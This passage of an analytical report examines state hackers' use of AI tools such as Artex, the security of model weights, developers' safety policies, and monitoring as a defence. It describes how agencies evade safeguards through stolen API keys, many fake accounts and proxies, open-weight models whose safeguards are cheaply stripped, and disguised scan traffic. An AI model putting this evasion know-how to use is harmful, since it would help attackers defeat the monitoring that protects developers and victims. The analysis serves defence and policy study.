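Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that Artex introduces no new methods of attack. Constantin (2026) adds in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that it typically sends a target many exploits for known flaws that the owner has not patched. By default, it does not conceal its activity. Defenders can recognise it by a burst of varied requests from one source, sent faster than any human could type.

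Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, says that users of these tools gain speed but are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. His company competes with the tools in a sense, but Microsoft's description of the traffic supports his claim. Users can make their traffic less conspicuous by changing the addresses and labels that identify it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that some label theirs as an authorised scan. In DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

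Axelrod and Iliev's timing model helps explain why a state would accept so much noise. Unlike a zero-day, a flaw that is already public has no secrecy to lose. An agency exploiting one risks only its access to the target network, which matters little if it can attack 50 others the same afternoon. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, needed to keep its access undetected until a crisis. Artex in its default form would be a poor choice for such an operation, because a defender who noticed the first burst of traffic could remove the intruder before the crisis came.

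### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of several recent break-ins at government agencies. Newspapers and officials were more confident in some parts of the story than in others.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese and North Korean state groups use Artex | Microsoft reported it from its own investigations |
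| Somebody recently broke into an FBI system | President Trump acknowledged it |
| China-linked hackers broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use | US officials were "quite confident" |
| China-linked hackers used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department | Some officials and experts thought it likely |
| The hackers did serious damage or stole important secrets | Unclear, according to the Times |
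| The Chinese government was responsible | China routinely denies such accusations, and its embassy had not responded |

The officials' degrees of confidence come from Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which summarises the Times report. The CIA declined to comment. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also declined and that the FBI and the White House did not immediately respond. Reuters could not independently verify the story. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters version, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, under a headline about "classified" systems, but the officials described the CIA's system as unclassified and used for analysing public information.

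The use of Artex in all three attacks is weak evidence of China's involvement by itself, though the New York Post, according to Inquisitr, treated it as a major sign. Artex is a Chinese program, but anybody can download it, and criminals and North Korean groups already had. Anthropic warned in September that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who was behind it. The officials became more confident after investigating the breaches, so they may have had better evidence than the use of Artex.

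AI may have affected the timing of the attacks more than their difficulty. Officials told the Times that it had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Dakota Cary, who also studied the i-Soon leak, said that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking Artex to the outages that hit Microsoft, American banks and air traffic that November, though some news stories mentioned them together.

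### Use that the companies cannot see

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. GTG-1002 drew attention because it worked so fast for so long. A team that asked a model to check one piece of code a day, from an account that looked like a software company's, would be much harder to distinguish from an honest customer. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent hurried users relative to careful ones.

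AI companies have no record of what a state does with an open-weight model on its own computers or with a model it trains in secret, so it is risky to judge the trend from their reports. If bans drove every state team to open-weight models, Anthropic and Google would find less misuse of their own models even if states launched as many AI-assisted attacks as before.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Martin points out that the company gave no overall figures on how much misuse it detects. A company that publishes a dramatic case advertises the power of its model and its own vigilance, and Microsoft and Google sell security services to the organisations they warn. However, a company may also prefer not to disclose that spies use its product. David Agranovich, a former White House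 official who now works on security at Google, complained that press coverage might blame Anthropic for misuse that nobody would know about if it had stayed silent. He predicted that companies would stop sharing such cases unless somebody rewarded or required disclosure.

It is even harder to tell how much AI added to these operations, because nobody ran the same campaigns without it. Midnight Blizzard was one of the world's most capable espionage groups long before it used Claude, and Microsoft says that state groups use Artex to speed up work they already did. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helps states attack more targets faster, but thinner evidence that it lets them do things they could not do before. That thinner evidence comes mostly from searches for new flaws, such as the one in Changsha.

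### What a ban costs a state

When a company bans a state team, the team loses its accounts and whatever work depended on them, but it can try to open new accounts or use somebody else's. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report, a political hacker, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacker's activity blended in with the owners' own. No state team in these cases is known to have done this, but an agency that routinely steals passwords could easily do the same.

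A banned team can also switch to a different model. This used to help less than it seemed to, because some of the alternatives secretly ran on commercial models. In February, Google described an underground service called Xanthorox that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. By the autumn, anyone with a copy of Artex could connect it to a cheap Chinese model that did not refuse the work.

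How much a ban from the best commercial AI model hinders a state agency depends mainly on how much worse the next model is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours of skilled staff time, and each target takes 40 hours without AI, five with the best commercial model, and eight with an open-weight model, because its results need more checking. The agency could attack 200 targets before the ban and 125 after it, which is still five times the 25 it could attack without AI. If the open-weight model improved until each target took five and a half hours, the ban would spare only about 18 targets instead of 75.

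These numbers are invented, and the true gap between models probably varies with the task. The attackers who used Artex mostly seem to have found cheap models good enough for scanning networks and trying known exploits, though the FBI's data do not separate states from criminals. Finding new flaws in well-protected software may require a stronger model. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have additional safeguards against cyberattacks. That is encouraging, but Fable reached the general public only in June 2026, less than three months before the end of the period the report covers, so attackers had little time to misuse it.

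A ban can also hurt a state by exposing its operation. After finding GTG-1002, Anthropic warned the organisations under attack, and after finding GTG-20006 it published traces that other defenders could search for. Switching to another model does not restore access to a victim who has changed the passwords. An agency that worries more about detection than about money therefore has a reason to avoid commercial models from the start, even if they are better and nobody has banned it.

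## Which attackers AI safeguards are built and tested to stop

An agency can try to steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's account checks or monitoring. Developers therefore need security against theft of the weights as well as safeguards against misuse.

Copying an AI model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model of that generation costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A state that spent $10 million stealing GPT-4 would save most of the cost of training it.

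### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5), which it developed partly through interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic hacking | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
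| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading hacking agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Even OC5, the top class of attacker on RAND's scale, has a limited budget, so the scale fits the fixed-budget model better than the idea of attackers with unlimited resources. Few states could pay for an OC5 operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its hacking, which is less than the cost of a single operation at the OC5 budget limit. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

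The budgets cover only the operation. RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the price of the exploit needed to break into it, because a state agency has usually already paid for its tools and servers and can reuse them many times. In Herley's cost formula, that earlier spending is F, so the agency decides based on c.

The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so a state team that spends two weeks and $5,000 on deceptive emails is still running an OC2 operation. Much of the recorded state activity, such as i-Soon's break-ins at $10,000 per inbox, would probably fall in the lower three classes.

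Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a developer needs to stop that class from stealing the weights. To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee or breaking in with guns. Experts then scored how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks.

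Eight of the 38 attack methods appear infeasible for attackers in the first three classes but feasible for those in OC4 or OC5. A company can therefore defend itself well against criminals yet have no defense against some methods that states use.

The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, so the upper half of the scale is less certain than the lower half. They disagreed most about attacks that read secrets from a machine's physical emissions, such as radio signals, and about whether an agency can draw on many zero-days. RAND thinks it may underestimate states, since many of the officials it interviewed said most of the top-level operations they knew of had never become public.

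### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. For each dangerous ability, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

| If a model can… | The industry should be able to show that… | Anthropic itself plans to… |
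|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | individuals and small teams gain little from misusing the model or stealing its weights | maintain or improve its existing filters, customer checks and security |
| replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | even well-funded teams are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with the weights | apply protections at least as strong to more types of request |
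| automate the work of top research teams | nobody gains much, "including those backed by top-tier states" | research security against "the world's best-resourced attackers" and monitor its own development more closely |

States appear by name only in the last row's recommendations. Anthropic's own plan for that row is to research how to stop such attackers, which is a much weaker promise than stopping them.

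For the second and third rows, the industry recommendation is roughly SL4 security, which is meant to withstand an agency's standard operations. Only SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation, and the weights of a model that could automate weapons research would surely be worth one. Anthropic adds that the required security level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers in other member countries would no longer have to treat it as a threat to their weights.

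These thresholds cover misuse involving weapons and automated research. Ordinary hacking, such as GTG-1002's espionage campaign, falls under Anthropic's separate rules for users. The policy therefore contains no specific commitments about the kind of state misuse that companies have reported.

Anthropic has changed its position on states several times since the start of 2025. According to its history of the policy, it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current policy refers instead to a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars, which could describe a small state programme or a rich terrorist group.

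In May 2025 Anthropic openly narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all sophisticated insiders. The change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic began to apply it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first release under the standard, Claude Opus 4, which came out the same month.

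The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic made some of its required protections, including RAND's higher security levels, conditional on other companies adopting them too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. When it announced the change, it also cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies.

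### Other developers and the European Union

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's levels. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and reserved SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework therefore aimed to stop states from stealing a model only in the second, most extreme case. Its misuse threshold for biological and similar weapons concerned attackers with limited resources. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

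The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its first biological threshold at meaningful help for novices. It defined its cyber thresholds by what a model could do, without distinguishing criminals from states. It listed the security controls that models above a threshold would need against theft. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

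The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies more say over which attackers to defend against. A developer that signs it must list the attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and needs to include states only if the developer expects attacks from them. The developer must also assess the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks or weapons, whoever the user is.

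A company can comply with any of the four documents without planning to defend against the strongest states, at least until its models can do much of the work of AI researchers.

### How secure the leading companies are

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and received no immediate comment from either company, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post.

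In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

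Anthropic's own statements support the claim, which otherwise rests on two anonymous sources and one outside expert rather than an audit. RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from its standard will probably fall a little short of SL3. According to Mehta, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that the company's security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques.

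Less capable people have also gained unauthorized access to AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. But the contractors did not need the weights to use the model, and an intelligence agency could recruit a contractor in the same position.

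TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 report which concluded that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing model weights. A former OpenAI researcher told its authors about two weaknesses that would allow such a theft. Somebody had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal chat, but the company had not addressed it.

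To improve security, the companies would have to change how they work as well as spend money. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. RAND's design for an SL5 facility, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, limits connectivity and keeps software fixed. A company that releases a new model every few months would find it hard to work under those restrictions.

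Guarding the weights also does not protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some valuable research ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival can also use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers as a customer and training its own model on them. Anthropic's September report on misuse mentions one case of illicit distillation involving the company's most capable models.

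High cost is less likely to prevent the theft of model weights than to prevent ordinary misuse, because there are only a few frontier models and a state agency that wants one can spend its whole budget on getting it.

### How much AI helps each class

RAND's classes describe what attackers can do with their own resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same classes to estimate how much AI adds to those capabilities. Its nine scenarios cover different attackers and targets, including an OC3 group using ransomware and an OC4 group disrupting infrastructure.

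The expected yearly damage in each scenario comes from multiplying four numbers:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Small gains compound in such a formula. If AI raised each of the four numbers by 20%, the damage would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

Nine security experts estimated the numbers for one scenario, given a model's scores on two standard sets of hacking tasks. Language models simulating experts estimated the numbers for the other scenarios, and a human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of additional damage were generally lower than the human experts'.

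The AI available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern by class of attacker, so their model does not support the common assumption that AI mainly helps amateurs, or the assumption that well-resourced states gain little because they already have what they need. All four numbers contributed to the increase across the scenarios. For states, though, most of the gain presumably comes from the last three, since AI will not greatly increase the number of intelligence agencies.

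These estimates are tentative. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the models they considered were much weaker than those of late 2026. The estimates also measure harm as economic damage, which suits ransomware better than espionage. A stolen list of informants may seriously harm a country without causing a loss measurable in dollars.

### What it takes to defeat the safeguards

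Developers test their misuse safeguards by paying outsiders to defeat them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan, set in February 2026, to build a largely automated system that would match or exceed the hundreds of participants in the company's bounty programme at finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hoped the system would eventually let it "stay ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams. In October it declared the February goal met, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological filters that ran from April to September.

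Matching the bounty hunters is an achievement, but they are an imperfect stand-in for a state. They face something like Herley's profit condition, whereas a state's salaried team can keep going for a year. The test also concerned biology, so it is weak evidence of how well filters against hacking would hold up.

In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts took about seven hours to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's bounty programme offered up to $25,000 that year for a comparable discovery. The exploit in Peter Williams's $2 million contract cost 80 times the maximum bounty.

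The comparison is rough because both figures are prices, not measurements of effort. Bounty hunters accept less money because the work is legal and helps their reputation. An exploit also gives an attacker access to a victim's device, while a way past a safeguard only gets help from a model. The seven-hour figure comes from professionals working on a model that newer ones have since replaced.

The price still gives some idea of who could afford to defeat such a safeguard. At $25,000, the discovery would cost more than the entire budget of an OC2 operation, while an OC3 operation could pay for 40 such discoveries and an OC4 operation for 400. That price would be out of reach for amateurs and lone professionals, but criminal syndicates and states could both easily afford it.

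A bigger factor is how many times an attacker can use the discovery before the developer notices. Suppose each use has a 1% chance of alerting the developer. The attacker can then expect about 100 uses, at $250 each. If better monitoring raises the chance to 10%, the attacker can expect about ten uses, at $2,500 each. An agency could easily pay that, but it would have to find a new way past the safeguards after about every ten uses, and it might run out of skilled people before it runs out of money.

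Developers can see every request to a hosted model, an advantage over the makers of phones and routers, who may never see an exploit used on a victim's equipment. The safeguards Anthropic planned in 2024 included slower checks of past conversations and rapid retraining of the filters when someone found a new way around them. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, such a method has low Stealth, meaning it is unlikely to remain usable after it is used, so a state may do better to save it for an important task. These safeguards don't work against an attacker who has stolen the model's weights and can run it elsewhere.

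### Whether to leave states out

Companies have a good argument for excluding states from their promises. A policy that claimed to stop the most capable agencies would be false, and customers and governments would rely on it in their planning. If companies admit the gap, customers and governments know that somebody else has to fill it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security, and the highest-ranked answer was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper also concludes that states threaten AI companies in ways no company can handle alone. Some of its authors work for firms that sell security services to AI companies, but a call for government deterrence would not obviously bring those firms business.

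A catastrophic misuse of AI might well need the money, laboratories and staff that states have and most criminals lack. Excluding state attackers can therefore leave out those who could do the most damage. The exclusion can also outlast the reasons for it. If each company waits for its competitors to pay for SL4 first, none will, and a government that reads the companies' policies may assume that experts consider the problem insoluble. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. It was written by people who helped write RAND's security scale, which suggests that they regard SL5 as difficult rather than impossible.

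Both arguments are stronger for theft than for misuse. A top-priority operation to steal a company's model weights may be more than any private firm can withstand. In the reported misuse cases, state teams used ordinary accounts, cover stories and widely available tools, and Anthropic caught several of them with the safeguards it already had. A policy that excludes "states" excludes these low-budget operations along with the expensive ones. A company could draw the line more precisely with RAND's scale, by promising to stop an OC3 operation whoever runs it and admitting that it cannot yet stop OC5.

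## Safeguards that do not depend on price

A safeguard on one company's model denies a state only the advantage that model has over the best alternative the state can use, and only until an alternative catches up. The state's budget hardly affects how much the safeguard denies it. Even an agency with billions to spend goes without an ability that only one company's model has, as long as the company refuses to sell it and keeps the weights secure. But if an equally good model is free to download, the safeguard makes no difference even to the poorest agency.

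### What a lead is worth

Suppose an agency could build a exploits a month with a restricted model and b with the best alternative. The restricted model keeps its lead for L months, and the safeguard succeeds in blocking a share e of the agency's use. The number of exploits the safeguard prevents in that time is

e (a − b) L

A hypothetical agency could build ten exploits a month with the restricted model and four without it. If the model's lead over open-weight models lasts six months, a safeguard that always works would leave the agency with 36 fewer exploits, and one that works half the time would leave it with 18 fewer. If somebody has already released an equally good open-weight model, the lead is zero, and even a perfect safeguard would not reduce the number of exploits.

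These numbers are invented, and the formula treats the lead as a gap that closes once. In practice the company keeps releasing better models and the alternatives keep following, so an agency that uses the alternatives can stay six months behind for years. How much output it loses depends on the speed of progress. If AI progress doubles, every d months, the number of exploits the same staff can build, an agency that is L months behind loses a fraction 1 − 2^(−L/d) of the exploits it could build with the leading model. With a six-month lag, the agency loses 29% of its output if doubling takes a year, and half if doubling takes six months. A short lead during fast progress can therefore reduce an agency's output more than a longer lead during slow progress.

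### How far the alternatives trail

Most recent tests put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), matched each open model with closed ones that did equally well and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeated the comparison in December with harder tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made similar comparisons, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

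| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI | Attacks on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4, or 5 until its weights came out |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 |
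| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

All the models named in the table are Chinese. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has shrunk, but it may be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and private tests are closer to the new problems an intruder meets.

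An average lag also hides sudden jumps. In spring 2026, restrictions kept most attackers from using AI models that could build exploits to take full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, but by autumn a model with that ability was free to download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model at hacking, could not build such an exploit for any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best American models succeeded on 20 on average. The following month, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56.

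The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded from this case that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But the model they cite took about five months to match Mythos Preview, and American companies had stronger models by then, so they still have a short lead.

The lead also differs from one state to another. China's agencies may be able to use Chinese models before their release, and the committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the best ones. North Korea has to rely on models it can download, buy or steal. If China limited foreign access to its best models, the lead over North Korea would grow while the lead over China stayed the same.

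### Restricted release

The simplest way to preserve a lead is to give the model to few people. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic, when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, withheld the model from general sale and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. OpenAI also restricts some of its models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. An attacker can keep rephrasing a refused request in an ordinary chatbot, but cannot send any requests to a restricted model without an account.

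How much the restriction withholds depends on the task. Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview's abilities and found a real jump in exploit building, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model improved the search for flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. An agency that is short of people who can write exploits therefore loses more from the restriction than one that is short of flaws to exploit.

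The obvious way for a state to get access is through a registered organisation. It could hack one, bribe an employee or set up a security company that passes the checks. If each registered organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an intruder in without noticing, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. States already try to break into the organisations that most need the model for defence. Even people who are not spies have obtained access, as contractors did in 2026 when they got an unfiltered key to Mythos Preview.

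Companies also refuse customers by nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would no longer serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places where it does not sell, such as China. This stops a Chinese state contractor that applies under its own name, but others evade such rules. According to the House committees' report, federal investigations found that major Chinese AI developers had used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to reach American models. If commercial companies can do this in bulk, an intelligence service can do it for a few operators.

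Restricted release is most secure when the list of users is short, but a short list leaves out most of the people who defend networks. A company that widens the list gives up some of its lead so that more defenders have access. The case for doing this gets stronger as open models catch up, because the lead then matters less.

### Monitoring as repeated detection

A state that does get an account has to use it, and the developer can watch. If each request has a chance q of exposing the account, the chance that n requests expose it is

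1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that a single request exposes the attacker, is 1%, then ten requests carry about a 10% chance of exposure, 100 carry 63% and 500 carry more than 99%. A state agency, like a criminal, will probably lose its account long before the 500th attempt if the developer is monitoring requests, so being able to pay for that many is of little use.

The agency can weaken this safeguard by using new identities. If it spreads its 500 requests over 50 accounts, the developer is still almost certain to catch at least one, but each account has only about a 10% chance of exposure, so the agency can expect to lose five and keep 45. The developer does better if it can connect the accounts through a shared payment card, server or working habit, since one mistake can then expose the whole operation. The agency can prevent some of these connections, but it has to maintain 50 convincing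 customer identities instead of one.

The formula also assumes that every request is a new chance of detection. If an agency discovers a type of request that the filter never flags, the 500th is as safe for the agency as the first. Human reviewers who look at a random sample of accounts would help because they don't depend on that filter.

Developers can raise q by telling each other what they find. Suppose an agency uses models from three companies, and each company has a 20% chance of recognising the operation on its own. If they share their findings, the chance that all three can block it is 49%. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper observes that state attackers share tools and methods with each other, while defenders often work alone.

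An agency can also avoid a developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own machines. This makes q zero and lets the agency retry refused requests for as long as it likes. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers needed only a few retries to get past the refusals. The safeguards inside such models are also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI and AISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, and the House committees say a few thousand dollars.

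Some state groups have already stopped using closed models, or never used them. Kang Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and malware development. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government, and the Israeli firm that analysed the attack could not identify the model they used. Lee points out that Chinese AI companies don't report on criminal use of their models.

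An agency that stops using a developer's model loses that model's lead over open models, which is four to seven months of ability on the figures above. That gives the developer some choice over how strict to be. Light monitoring may keep a few careless state teams on the model, where the developer can see them, while strict monitoring pushes them to a weaker model where nobody can. Pushing them out seems worthwhile if the developer's model is far ahead at building exploits. If open models have already matched it, the developer learns more by letting the teams stay until it has identified the operation and can warn the victims.

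### Distillation and chips

Governments can try to lengthen the strongest models' lead by slowing the development of alternatives. One target is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

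Chinese developers get a lot from little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, together. Something else must keep Zhipu within months of the lead, perhaps distillation, skilled researchers or published methods. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason for the narrow gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

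Monitoring should work better against distillation than against spying, because a company needs answers in bulk to train a model. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing an account, an operator who sends 100 requests has about a 1% chance of exposure, while one who sends 100,000 is almost certain to be caught. Distillers therefore need many accounts, which is why they use proxies and false names. Developers could respond with stricter identity checks for large customers, but these would burden honest customers and could not recover answers already collected.

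The other target is computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips to China, so Chinese developers rented chips abroad. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects a year or more between major releases, twice the present interval, if it loses such access completely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap with competitors at up to nine months.

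In the opening example, extending the lead from six months to nine would deprive the agency of 54 exploits instead of 36. But the rule was only two weeks old at the start of December, so there is no evidence yet that it has lengthened the lead. Chinese companies can look for data centres that evade the rule, or use more Chinese chips.

Chip controls slow only the training of new models. An agency that wants GLM-5.3 already has it and can run it cheaply. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack on the Firefox browser that GLM-5.3 developed with $1,000 worth of computing. No government could keep an intelligence service from renting or buying that much computing.

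### Giving defenders the model first

A lead has lasting value if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would later have exploited. In the opening example, the agency builds ten exploits a month as soon as an open model catches up. If defenders have already fixed 30% of the flaws that such a model can find and use, the agency builds only about seven a month, and this reduction lasts after the lead is gone. Repairs hinder rich and poor attackers alike, because an exploit stops working once its flaw is fixed, however much money the attacker has.

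Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Z.ai also gave security partners early access, but it released the weights after only two weeks. The count of 10,000 does not show how many flaws owners had patched by then, or how many an attacker could have used.

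Fixing flaws can even help attackers for a while. Open-source projects usually publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users, and anybody who reads the change can work out what was wrong. When Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on this task, it reverse-engineered fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox, which has about 200 million users, and turned them into working attacks on six recent releases. Just by getting a victim to load a web page, an attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords. An agency could use this kind of attack without drawing on its stockpile of secret flaws.

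If defenders find flaws faster than users install updates, the fixes from a programme like Glasswing can give attackers a steady supply of hints. Software makers can ship each update sooner after publishing the code for the fix, or withhold the code until the update is ready. Di Tizio and colleagues' patching simulation suggests that how quickly users install updates matters at least as much.

### Wasting attackers' time

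Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably an intruder. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) proposes decoys that remember each attacker. An intruder who installs a backdoor on Monday still finds it there on Thursday, and keeps working on a machine that contains nothing of value. A language model writes the decoy's replies, and a separate record of files and programs keeps them consistent.

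They describe the attacker's decision with the formula

U = p q V − C

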